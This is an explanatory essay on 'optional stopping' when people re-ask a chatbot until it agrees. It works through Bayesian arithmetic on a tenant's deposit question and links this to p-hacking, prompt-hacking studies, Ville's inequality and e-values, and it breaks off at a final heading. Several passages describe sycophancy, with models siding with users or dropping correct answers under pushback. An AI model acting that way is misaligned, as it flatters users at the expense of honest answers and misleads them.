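# Asking an AI Again Until It Agrees: Optional Stopping and False Confidence

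## Re-asking an AI and the statistical idea of optional stopping

Re-asking an AI means asking it a question it has already answered. This is often reasonable, since a chatbot's first answer can be wrong. It becomes misleading when the person decides whether to keep asking based on the answers. For example, a tenant who has moved out of a flat believes that her landlord must return her deposit within 14 days. She asks a chatbot whether this is true, and it says no. She regenerates the answer and gets another no. On the third try she gets a yes and stops, satisfied.

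The law did not change while she was pressing the button, and she told the chatbot nothing new. She tested her belief and stopped as soon as the chatbot agreed with it. Statisticians call this optional stopping, which means using the results so far to decide when to stop collecting evidence. The user's claim is the statement being tested, here the 14-day deadline. It may be true or false, and the user hopes the AI will endorse it.

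### Why a second answer can differ from the first

The tenant regenerated the answer, which takes the least effort. She could also have reworded the question, opened a new chat, switched to another model, or told the model in the same chat that she doubted the answer. A changed answer can come from chance, from the new wording, or from hints in the conversation about what she wants to hear. How much each cause contributes depends on how she re-asks.

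When a user regenerates an answer without changing the question, any difference in the new answer comes mostly from chance. A language model produces its answer in small pieces of text, and the software normally picks each piece at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The newest models still vary in this way. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 questions that people find easy to 18 models, six times each. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on all 16 runs, four on each of four closely related questions, those five averaged about 86%. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on this stricter measure came from questions that a model answered correctly on some runs and wrongly on others.

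Chance affects an AI's answer more when the question is a close call. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small, older OpenAI models 50 times which of two good responses was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict. The verdict never changed on about three questions in ten, but on one question 56% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. So a user who keeps regenerating will get a yes soonest on close questions, where a single yes is the weakest evidence.

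Rewording a question can itself change the answer. When Yagubyan reworded the same request, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available models with questions that already name a possible answer. In their worked example, a person wants to sue a shop that has closed and asks whom to file against. The answer was yes both to "Is this a courts question?" and to "This is not a courts question, correct?" Kim and colleagues attribute this to the assumption built into the question, which they distinguish from any pressure to please. A tenant who changes "Must my landlord return the deposit within 14 days?" to "He has to return it within 14 days, right?" may get a yes for this reason alone.

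It is hard to tell how much of a change in an AI's answer is due to wording and how much to chance unless someone also asks the identical question twice. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments, using both repeated and reworded questions. Two answers to the identical question pointed the same way 76.2% of the time. Answers to questions with opposite slants, such as whether a treatment works and whether it does not work, pointed the same way 72.0% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore occurred even when the wording stayed the same. Another model scored the answers, however, so some of the disagreement may be due to scoring errors.

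A new chat clears the earlier conversation, including whatever it revealed about the user's hopes, but some information remains if the product keeps a memory of the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, but with exceptions. For example, information about the user had no such effect on GPT 5.1.

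Another model has been trained differently, so it makes partly different mistakes. Yagubyan's two models agreed on 76% of the verdicts. Some products make it easy to switch models. GitHub (2025) added a retry button to its Copilot assistant that sends the same prompt to a model the user chooses. The button also sends the whole previous conversation, so the new model receives every hint that the old one had.

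Pushback is a follow-up that doubts or contradicts the AI's answer, with or without offering another. It makes clear what the user wants. The main worry with pushback is sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user whether or not the user is right. Models sometimes drop a correct answer just because the user disagrees.

A message that adds a new argument or new facts differs from all of these. If the tenant pastes in the deposit clause from her lease, or mentions which country she lives in, she has changed the question, and the new material may warrant a different answer. The distinction can be hard to draw because people often add a fact while rewording. A workable test is whether the message would give a stranger who didn't know which answer the tenant wanted a reason to reconsider the answer. Asking "Are you sure?" or repeating the same argument would not.

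### What the three answers are worth

We can calculate how far wrong the tenant has gone. The agreement rate is the chance that a single answer endorses her claim. It is q1 if the claim is true and q0 if it is false. If, for illustration, q1 is 0.75 and q0 is 0.25, a yes is three times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false. This ratio, q1 divided by q0, is the likelihood ratio of a yes. The likelihood ratio of a no is (1 − q1) divided by (1 − q0), which here is one third.

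A Bayesian update is the rule for turning such ratios into a degree of belief. It works on odds:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio of the answer

Say the tenant starts out 75% sure, which is odds of 3 to 1. Each no divides the odds by three, so the first takes her to even odds, or 50%, and the second to 1 to 3, or 25%. The yes triples the odds, which returns her to 50%. This 50% is her warranted confidence, the probability of the claim given every answer she received and how each was obtained.

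If she forgets the two noes and counts only the yes, her odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1, and she ends up 90% sure. Counting all three answers would have lowered her confidence from 75% to 50%. Her belief inflation is the difference between the confidence she ends with and the warranted confidence, here 40 percentage points.

The first of the calculation's two assumptions is that the answers are independent. If all three rest on the same outdated web page in the training data, they carry less information than three independent answers would. The effective number of answers is the number of independent answers that would carry the same information, and it can be well below three.

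The calculation also assumes that the answers do not depend on what the tenant wants. Sycophancy raises both agreement rates. If q1 were 0.95 and q0 were 0.90, a yes would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, making it very weak evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) study a more general case in which a chatbot chooses examples to fit the hypothesis the user has stated. In their account, a user who mistakes these examples for impartial evidence grows steadily more confident in the hypothesis without getting closer to the truth, even if the user is unbiased and updates without logical error.

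### Stopping early and keeping only the last answer

A stopping rule determines when the user stops asking. The tenant's unstated rule was to ask until the answer was yes. Anyone who follows that rule for long enough will get a yes, provided the model gives one now and then. Eventually getting a yes is then no evidence, since it would happen whether the claim was true or false, but the number of noes before it is informative.

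People easily confuse two faults here. The first is stopping when the tally looks good, as when a user writes down every answer but quits as soon as the yeses are ahead. The record is complete, but its end point depends on the answers. The second is keeping only the welcome answer. A user can do this without optional stopping, for instance by deciding beforehand to ask three times and then remembering only the answer they liked. The tenant did both, but discarding the noes accounts for all of her 40 points. If she had counted all three answers in the arithmetic above, she would have ended at 50%, even though she stopped on a yes.

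The software can discard earlier answers for her. In the OpenAI user forum thread *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, ZhurinovBeket asked why earlier answers had vanished, and a reply explained that the "Try again" button now replaced the previous answer. By August 2026 there were arrows leading back to earlier versions, but users in the thread *Urgent regression* (2026) reported that the arrows disappeared when they reloaded the page.

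### From fuse inspection to prompt-hacking

Statisticians worried about optional stopping decades before chatbots existed. Armitage (2013), in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, traced his interest in it to wartime arms production. Inspectors judged a large batch of fuses from a sample. To save work, they tested a few first, passed or failed the batch if the result was clear, and tested more only if it was doubtful. Abraham Wald generalised the theory, and Armitage brought the method to medicine, where doctors have an ethical reason to end a trial early if one treatment is plainly better.

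All these schemes use the data to determine when to stop, but they fix the stopping rule in advance and adjust for it in the analysis. Without that adjustment, a researcher who keeps testing is more and more likely to find a difference by chance. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts McPherson's calculation that ten unadjusted looks at the data can raise a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%.

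The statistician Frank Anscombe disagreed that checking results along the way does harm. Reviewing Armitage's book in 1963, he called sequential analysis "a hoax". He argued that experimenters may stop whenever they like, because the interpretation should rest on the results they got and not on results they might have got. But his experimenters keep all their results, so his argument does not justify accepting an AI's yes while leaving out two earlier noes.

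Yudkowsky's essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007) extends the problem from laboratories to private reasoning. He observes that people in real life have to decide when they have seen enough, as a house-hunter does. A person with a hidden motive to accept the best option so far tends to stop looking (motivated stopping), and a person with a hidden motive to reject it tends to call for more evidence (motivated continuation). The tenant did both within a minute, since she wanted to hear more after each no and stopped after the yes.

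One of Yudkowsky's warning signs fits her case better than the other. He advises suspicion when someone stops at a comfortable conclusion while plenty of evidence is still quick and easy to get, and pressing the button a fourth time would have taken her seconds. But his sign of motivated continuation is a demand for hard-to-get evidence that nobody can gather soon. Re-asking takes almost no effort, so it would not match that sign.

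In psychology, the same habits caused a scandal over published research. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) described researchers who try one analysis after another and report only what "worked". They cited a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at the results. To show that such freedom can produce false findings, they ran a real experiment and reported that hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made students almost a year and a half younger. Their proposed rules address the two faults separately. Authors must set the rule for ending data collection before they begin, and they must report every experimental condition, including the failures.

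Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn later named the practice p-hacking, after the p-value that researchers use to judge whether a result is statistically significant. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), they recalled that everyone had thought it wrong in the way jaywalking is wrong, until simulations convinced them that it was closer to bank robbery.

Researchers drew the comparison with AI soon after they began using language models to analyse data. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) use the title term for adjusting prompts until the output supports the desired conclusion. They coin "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) for the systematic version. They also take up Meredith Ringel Morris's complaint that researchers do not report how many prompts failed before one succeeded. Those failed prompts correspond to the tenant's two noes. The paper is an opinion piece about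 scientists and contains no measurements.

Kosch and Feger also note a limit to the analogy. A statistical test is a neutral tool that people misuse, but a language model is itself biased, so even one honest prompt can mislead. A better stopping rule would therefore solve only part of the tenant's problem. She also differs from the p-hacking scientist, whose readers never see the failed analyses. The tenant saw both noes herself, so she has to forget them or explain them away to be convinced by the final answer.

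In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) have since measured prompt-hacking on two tasks in which the effect a dishonest researcher would want was absent. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. In one task, the models had to pick out AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two days of eating had fewer calories, when the later day had fewer half the time. In about 73% of cases where a combination produced the false result on one model, it failed to do so on the next model released.

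Thomas and colleagues conclude that most such hacks do not transfer. On the calorie task, a combination counted as a hack if it favoured the later day in at least 53% of about 100 comparisons, which would happen by chance about three times in ten. Many of those hacks may therefore have been chance results, which would be a simpler explanation for why they did not transfer.

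## How much belief is inflated when answers are independent

A researcher who tries eleven prompts can get a false result by luck, and so can a tenant who keeps regenerating an answer. The arithmetic is exact if the answers are independent, meaning the chance of a yes depends only on whether the claim is true, not on earlier answers. A later section adjusts for answers that share errors.

### What a yes is worth depends on how it came

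Suppose a chatbot endorses claims like the tenant's 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false, so q1 is 0.8 and q0 is 0.2. A single yes then has a likelihood ratio (q1 / q0) of 4, which makes her 80% sure if she starts at even odds. That is correct if she asked only once. But a user who counts only the last answer will also report 80% after two tries or twenty, because the last answer is always a yes.

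Now suppose she tells a friend that the chatbot agreed with her, and that she had been willing to ask up to five times. She doesn't mention how many tries she needed. The friend has to compare how often this would happen with a true claim and with a false one. The tenant fails only if all five answers are no. With a true claim, the chance of five noes is 0.2^5, or 0.03%, so she gets a yes 99.97% of the time. With a false claim, the chance of five noes is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so she still gets a yes 67% of the time. For a limit of n tries, the likelihood ratio of getting a yes at some point is

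[1 − (1 − q1)^n] / [1 − (1 − q0)^n]

With a limit of five tries, the ratio is 1.49, which raises the friend's belief from 50% to about 60%. As the limit n grows, getting at least one yes becomes nearly certain whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio falls towards 1. The friend should be 53% sure if the limit was ten tries, and barely more than 50% sure if it was twenty.

The tenant knows more than her friend, because she saw on which try the yes came. With these agreement rates, each no divides her odds by four. If the first yes comes on try k, after k − 1 noes, the likelihood ratio is

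(q1 / q0) × [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^(k − 1)

She should therefore be 80% confident if the yes came on the first try, 50% on the second, 20% on the third and 6% on the fourth. A yes on the second try cancels the no before it, so her confidence returns to the 50% she started with. If the first yes comes on the third try, she should be less confident than before she asked, because the AI would usually have said yes sooner if the claim were true.

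Imagine 1,000 users with a true claim and 1,000 with a false one, all undecided at first. Each user asks up to five times and stops at the first yes.

| First yes came on | Users with a true claim | Users with a false claim | Warranted confidence | Confidence from the last answer alone | Belief inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try 1 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Try 2 | 160 | 160 | 50% | 80% | 30 |
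| Try 3 | 32 | 128 | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| Try 4 | 6 | 102 | 6% | 80% | 74 |
| Try 5 | 1 | 82 | 2% | 80% | 78 |
| Any of the five | 1,000 | 672 | 60% | 80% | 20 |

(Rounding makes the column for true claims add up to 999.)

All 1,672 users who got a yes report 80% confidence, but only 60% of them are right, so their belief inflation averages 20 percentage points. Users who got a yes on the first try have no inflation. Among those who needed more than one try, 30% are right, and their inflation averages 50 points.

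### The same formula in medical research

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derived the formula for a yes within n tries in another setting, where several research teams test the same question and attention goes to whichever team gets a positive result. There, q1 is a study's power, the chance of detecting a real effect, and q0 is the significance level, the chance of reporting an effect that isn't there.

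Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. A positive result from one study with 60% power and a 5% significance level multiplies the odds for a variant by 12, from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run such studies and at least one gets a positive result, the odds rise much less than they would after a positive result from a single study. Ioannidis prints a probability of 1.5 in 10,000, but his formula gives about 2.5 in 10,000.

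The remedy in research is to require more than one positive result. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extended the formula to cover at least r positive results out of n studies. When ten studies with 80% power test a claim with prior odds of 1 to 10, the claim is only about 20% likely to be true if at least one study is positive, but 90% likely if at least three are.

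The same is true of the chatbot. If an undecided user asks five times and gets at least three yeses, the claim is 94% likely to be true, which is higher than after a single yes on a single try. Asking five times does no harm in itself, but a yes is weaker evidence when the user would have settled for one yes in five tries. Moonesinghe and colleagues add that nobody may hide the negative results, a condition that applies here too.

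### When inflation is large and when it is negligible

Average inflation depends on the user's starting belief. With the same chatbot and a limit of five tries, it is about 20 points for a user who starts at 50% and 23 points for one who starts at 20%. It falls to 4 points for a user who starts at 90% and to less than half a point for one who starts at 99%, because neither has much room to become more confident. But these are averages, and most users with a probably true claim get their yes on the first try. A user who starts at 90% and gets her first yes on the third try will report 97% when 69% is warranted.

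The agreement rates matter in a less obvious way. The table shows an undecided user's confidence with five imaginary models.

| Model | q1 | q0 | Counting only the last answer | Yes within five tries | First yes on the third try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Very reliable | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 1% |
| Close to a coin flip | 0.55 | 0.45 | 55% | 51% | 45% |
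| Agreeable | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 50% | 21% |
| Cautious | 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% | 90% | 88% |

Forgetting one "no" multiplies the user's odds by (1 − q0) / (1 − q1), so it inflates the user's belief more when a "no" is stronger evidence against the claim. The factor is 4 for the fairly reliable model, 99 for the very reliable one and 1.4 for the cautious one.

With the very reliable model, a late yes is badly misleading but rare. A false claim gets a yes within five tries less than 5% of the time. Even if the answers aren't independent, the chance can't exceed 5%, which is five tries multiplied by the 1% false-yes rate of each. *Experimentwise Error Rate*, an online statistics text, gives the same rule for significance tests, where the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the number of tests multiplied by the false-alarm rate of each.

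Asking a model until it agrees is nearly harmless only when the model is cautious. For example, a model might often overlook an obscure exception in the law but almost never invent one. If it fails to find an exception twice and then finds one, the two failures are weak evidence against it, and the user was right to keep asking.

The agreeable model has the same agreement rates as the earlier example of sycophancy. A user who knows how little evidence its yes provides gains almost no false confidence from it. But if she mistakenly believes that the model is fairly reliable, she will report 80% confidence after a yes on the first try, when only 51% is warranted. Her belief is then inflated by 29 points before she has asked again.

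Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, found a real model of this kind. They gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ten times, with the same prompt, whether research had supported each one. According to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, the free version they used in 2025, GPT-5 mini, was right 80% of the time overall but only 16.4% of the time on hypotheses that research had not supported. It said yes to those about 84% of the time, so q0 was about 0.84. Since q1 can't be more than 1, a yes could multiply the odds by at most 1.2, taking an undecided reader from 50% to no more than 55%.

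The university describes the overall score as about 60% better than chance, which is too generous. For a model with these results to score 80%, research must have supported at least 76% of the hypotheses, so a program that always answered yes would have scored at least 76%. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, and newer ones may answer yes less readily. There were also large differences between questions that the averages don't show. ChatGPT gave the right answer all ten times for 73% of the statements, but split five to five on several others.

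### How this compares with p-hacking

Statisticians usually measure the harm of repeated testing by the false-positive rate, the chance of a positive result when there is nothing to find. A test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of 5% if the researcher runs it once, which corresponds to q0.

In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how the false positive rate grows when a researcher adds data and tests again after each addition. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints their results, which fill the two middle columns below. The last column shows the chance of at least one false positive in n tests, 1 − 0.95^n, if the researcher instead discards the old data and draws a new sample for each test.

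| Number of tests, each at the 5% level | Growing data, continuous measurements | Growing data, either/or outcomes | New data for every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% | 99.4% |

Newer simulation results are consistent with the older figures. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with 100 unadjusted looks at the data and found that 37.6% of the studies produced false positives.

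The rate climbs slowly with growing data because successive tests share most of their observations. The 100th test adds only one observation to the 99 used in the 99th, so the result can't change much. The rate climbs even more slowly with either/or outcomes, partly because small samples of this kind can't produce a significant result. If two treatments are equally good, the first five comparisons will all favour the same treatment one time in 16, which is more than 5%, so even a unanimous result can't be significant with fewer than six comparisons.

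A tenant who keeps only her latest answer belongs in the last column, because her earlier noes don't count against a new yes. Someone who keeps a tally of all her answers is more like the researcher with growing data, and the next section covers her case. The tenant's risk is also higher than that column suggests, because her q0 is 20% rather than 5%. If the claim is false, she has a 67% chance of getting a yes within five tries. A researcher running fresh 5% tests would need about 22 tries to reach the same chance.

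Researchers have more ways to get the result they want than adding data. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples containing no real effect and gave an imaginary researcher four kinds of freedom, each of which raised the false-positive rate above 5%:

- choosing between two outcome measures or averaging them raised it to 9.5%
- adding ten observations per group if the first 20 gave no significant result raised it to 7.7%
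- deciding whether to adjust for gender raised it to 11.7%
- deciding whether to drop one of three experimental groups raised it to 12.6%

A researcher who used all four freedoms got a false positive 60.7% of the time. The rate is so high because each freedom multiplies the number of tests available. For example, three ways of measuring the outcome at two sample sizes already make six tests. A researcher who began with ten observations per group and tested after every further one, up to 50, got a false positive 22.1% of the time, though many colleagues had told Simmons et al. that such frequent checking had only a trivial effect.

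Their experiment with the Beatles song used several of these freedoms at once. They checked the results after roughly every ten participants and left out a third group, who had heard a children's song. They also adjusted for the age of each participant's father. Without that adjustment, the difference in age between the groups shrank from almost a year and a half to less than a year and was no longer significant.

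### What happens when researchers can choose the model and the prompt

A user who rewords her question or switches to another model has freedoms like these. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices affect results when researchers use language models to label texts. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, using five to seven prompts for each task. Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with every set of AI labels. They set the models' randomness to zero, so the results varied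 with the choice of model and prompt, not by chance.

In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one found a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, the figure for false positives was still 69.7%.

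These percentages correspond to the chance of a yes within n tries, since they show how often at least one combination gave a wrong result. The counterpart of q0 is the chance that a single combination, picked without looking at the result, gives a false positive, which was between 26% and 30% for the seven best models. If attempts were independent, four would find a false positive about 70% of the time. Baumann and colleagues had at least 35 combinations of these models and prompts, yet found one at the same 70% rate. Most combinations must therefore have repeated one another's results, so the formula for independent answers would greatly overstate how quickly false positives build up.

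In a blog post, *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card accepts that researchers have this much latitude but questions how the study counts errors. The study treats the human labels as the truth, although a good model may sometimes label more accurately than the people did. It also includes many artificial hypotheses, such as whether texts containing a certain word differ from the rest. The word can influence a model's labels, which makes a difference between the groups more likely. Card would have preferred more emphasis on a test in which the researchers split the texts at random, because any consistent difference there would certainly be false.

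His objections weaken the claim that 94.4% of these results were false, but not the evidence that researchers had room to choose their result. In 99.2% of the cases where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination also showed none. A researcher could thus get either conclusion for almost any of these hypotheses, whichever was true. The models are now old, and the larger ones made fewer errors than the smaller ones, so the rates for current models are probably lower.

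Baumann and colleagues regard this practice as different from p-hacking because it changes the data, not the analysis. Card replies that the texts are the data and labelling them is part of the analysis, so the practice is a special case of p-hacking. The distinction matters little for someone re-asking a chatbot, since the answer she selects is also her conclusion and she does no separate analysis.

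### Where the comparison with p-hacking fails

A researcher who runs a test at the 5% level knows the false-positive rate in advance, because statisticians designed the test to have it. Patra and Jha call this a guarantee, and stress that it holds only if the researcher collects and analyses the data as the method requires. Optional stopping breaks the guarantee. A chat user has no such guarantee to begin with, because she hasn't chosen an error rate and doesn't know q0 for her question. She also rarely limits the number of tries, so the n in the formula has no definite value. The number of noes she got before the yes is a better guide, if she remembers it.

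The usual correction for testing data several times is to require a stronger result from each test. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% over ten tests, Ludbrook gives thresholds of about 1.1% for each test on growing data and 0.5% for each independent test. A chat user can't require a stronger yes in the same way, because a yes on the fourth try may be worded just like a yes on the first.

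Many users never state a hypothesis. If the tenant asks "What are my rights over the deposit?", she decides whether the answer supports her only after reading it, much like a researcher who chooses the outcome measure after seeing the data. She might accept "usually within 14 days, though it depends on the contract" as a yes. Suppose that accepting such hedged answers raises q1 from 0.8 to 0.9 and q0 from 0.2 to 0.4. The likelihood ratio of a yes then drops from 4 to 2.25, and the chance that a false claim gets a yes within five tries rises from 67% to 92%.

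Repeating the successful question may not expose the problem. Thomas and colleagues point out that a hacked result can look reproducible, because anyone who runs the chosen prompt on the same model may get similar output. If the tenant found a wording that reliably produces a yes, her friend can use it and get a yes too, but that second yes adds little evidence because the tenant picked the wording for its result. If she instead got her yes by regenerating the same question, and the answers are independent, her friend's attempt is a fair new test. If the claim is false, her friend will get a no four times out of five.

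## Whether stopping early misleads someone who counts every answer

A tenant who keeps only her latest answer will get a yes in the end whether or not her claim is true. Suppose she instead writes down every answer and counts them all, but still stops when she likes the total. With the same chatbot (q1 = 0.8, q0 = 0.2), each yes multiplies her odds by 4 and each no divides them by 4. The likelihood ratio of her whole record is therefore

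4^(number of yeses − number of noes)

If her answers are no, yes, yes, the ratio is 4, and she stops because she has more yeses than noes. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether that 4 is weaker evidence than the same 4 from someone who had planned to ask three times.

### Why the stopping rule might not matter

Leonard Savage, an American statistician who treated probability as a person's degree of belief, argued that the two are equally strong. He made his case to a London seminar in July 1959, and *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) contains his lecture and the discussion that followed. He relied on the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and that multiplying all those probabilities by the same number doesn't change the evidence.

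The tenant got two yeses and a no. Someone who plans three questions can get that total in three orders, with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384 if the claim is true and 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096 if it is false. Someone who stops as soon as the yeses are ahead can get it only in the order no, yes, yes, because a yes on the first try would have ended the session. The probabilities are then 0.128 and 0.032. Under both plans, the total is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The stopping rule changes the number of possible orders, but that number is the same for a true claim and a false one, so it cancels out of the ratio.

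Savage's example was a researcher who finds six red-eyed flies among 100. The researcher may have planned to examine 100 flies, or to stop at the sixth red-eyed one. He may even have stopped because he thought he had enough data to overthrow a theory that only about 1% of flies have red eyes. According to Savage, finding six in 100 is the same evidence in every case.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the argument's one condition, which is that the stopping rule must not depend on the unknown quantity itself. The tenant's rule meets this condition because it depends only on the answers she has seen. She would violate it if she stopped because a lawyer had told her she was right, since her stopping would then be evidence too.

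### Why frequentists object

Frequentists judge a method by how often it would lead to error if people used it repeatedly. In the discussion, Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a flaw. If someone deliberately stops once the data are far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

The philosopher Deborah Mayo develops this objection in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), which describes an imaginary researcher who finds no significant effect after 10 trials, goes on to 20, then 30, and reaches the 5% significance level on trial 169. If there is no effect, a researcher who tests after every trial has a 53% chance of a "significant" result within 1,000 trials, and is certain to get one eventually if she never gives up. Mayo holds that data support a claim only if the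 test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were, which a test continued until it reaches significance cannot do. In a blog post, *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), she says a hypothesis that passes this way has passed with low or even minimal severity.

Savage accepted the calculation but blamed the significance level, which he thought a poor measure of evidence. For example, 60 heads in 100 tosses and 5,100 heads in 10,000 are both two standard deviations from an even split, so both are significant at roughly the 5% level. But when a fair coin is compared with a coin whose bias could equally well be anything, the likelihood ratio against the fair coin is about 0.9 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so the longer run favours the fair coin by about 11 to 1. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) examines what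 happens when someone tosses a fair coin until the count of heads is a chosen number of standard deviations from an even split. The count always gets that far eventually, however small the p-value required, but the result is unlikely to give a large likelihood ratio against the fair coin.

### A limit on how often persistence can succeed

Armitage asked whether a persistent Bayesian could also be sure of reaching any conclusion. Savage replied that this was as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* records his example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. He draws one ball at a time, puts it back, and continues until the likelihood ratio for "mostly red" exceeds 10. Each red ball triples the ratio and each black one divides it by three, so he needs to draw three more reds than blacks, which gives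 a ratio of 27. If the urn is mostly black, the chance that he never reaches it is 26/27, even if he draws forever.

The general rule is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. By this rule, if the tenant's claim is false, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The ratio for a false claim therefore has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

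Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain such limits with a betting game. Suppose the tenant starts with £1 and bets all her money on each answer. A yes multiplies her money by 4, and a no leaves her with a quarter of it. These odds would be fair if her claim were false, because each pound she bet would then return an average of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = £1. Her money in pounds always equals the likelihood ratio of the answers so far.

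If she can't borrow, she can't leave a fair game with more than £1 on average, whatever rule she uses to decide when to leave. If her chance of ever reaching £64 were greater than 1/64, she could exceed that average by planning to leave at £64, so the chance must be 1/64 or less.

We can also calculate the exact chance that the yeses ever get three ahead when the claim is false. Let p be the chance that they ever get one ahead. Either the first answer is a yes, with probability 0.2, or it is a no and the yeses then have to gain two, which has probability p². So p = 0.2 + 0.8p², which means p is 1/4 or 1. Being one ahead means a ratio of 4, so Ville's inequality limits p to at most 1/4 and rules out 1. To get three ahead, the yeses have to gain one three times, so the chance is (1/4)³ = 1/64.

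| When the user stops | Confidence she reports, starting from 50% | Chance of getting there if the claim is true | Chance of getting there if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeses one ahead | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| Yeses two ahead | 94% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Yeses three ahead | 98.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| First yes, earlier noes forgotten | 80% | 100% | 100% |

If 1,000 users with true claims and 1,000 with false ones keep asking until the yeses outnumber the noes, however long it takes, all 1,000 with true claims eventually stop, and so do 250 of the others. Of these 1,250 users, 80% are right, which matches the confidence they report, so they have no belief inflation. If all 2,000 instead count only their latest answer, each eventually gets a yes and reports 80% confidence, but only half are right.

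The frequentists are still right that stopping early misleads a user slightly more often. A user who asks once about a false claim has a 20% chance of getting a yes, while one who keeps asking until yeses outnumber noes has a 25% chance of reaching that point, even with unlimited tries. She can make the risk as small as she likes by waiting for a bigger lead.

In practice the risk is often below Ville's limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Lv and colleagues, 2026) shows that one cause is overshoot. If the tenant wants a ratio of at least 20, the ratio has to jump from 16 to 64, so a false claim succeeds 1.6% of the time, below the limit of 5%. In one of the paper's examples, with agreement rates of 0.9 and 0.5 and up to 50 observations, the chance of reaching 20 is 3.5%.

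Ramdas and colleagues extend the betting idea beyond likelihood ratios. They define an e-value as any calculated value that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. A large e-value is evidence against that hypothesis, just as a large win is evidence against a bookmaker's odds. With a running series of suitable e-values, researchers may stop at any time, for any reason, without fixing a rule in advance. Ramdas and colleagues present this as the answer to what Anscombe called "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

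The two camps disagree less than they seem to when both hypotheses make definite predictions. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) notes that likelihood ratios keep their meaning under optional stopping and also limit the error rate, which p-values don't do if the decision to stop depends on the data. George Barnard, a British statistician, had already suggested a compromise at the 1959 seminar. Savage had learned the stopping-rule principle from him in 1952, and at first thought it scandalous that a professional could advance "an idea so patently wrong". By 1959, Barnard said that the stopping rule is irrelevant when choosing between fully specified hypotheses, but relevant when testing a single hypothesis with no stated alternative. For example, if a researcher vowed to continue a test of extrasensory perception until it reached the 1 in 10,000 level, Barnard would consider how long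 that took.

By Barnard's criterion, the tenant can ignore her stopping rule only if she knows how often the chatbot answers yes to true claims and how often it answers yes to false ones.

### When the protection holds only on average

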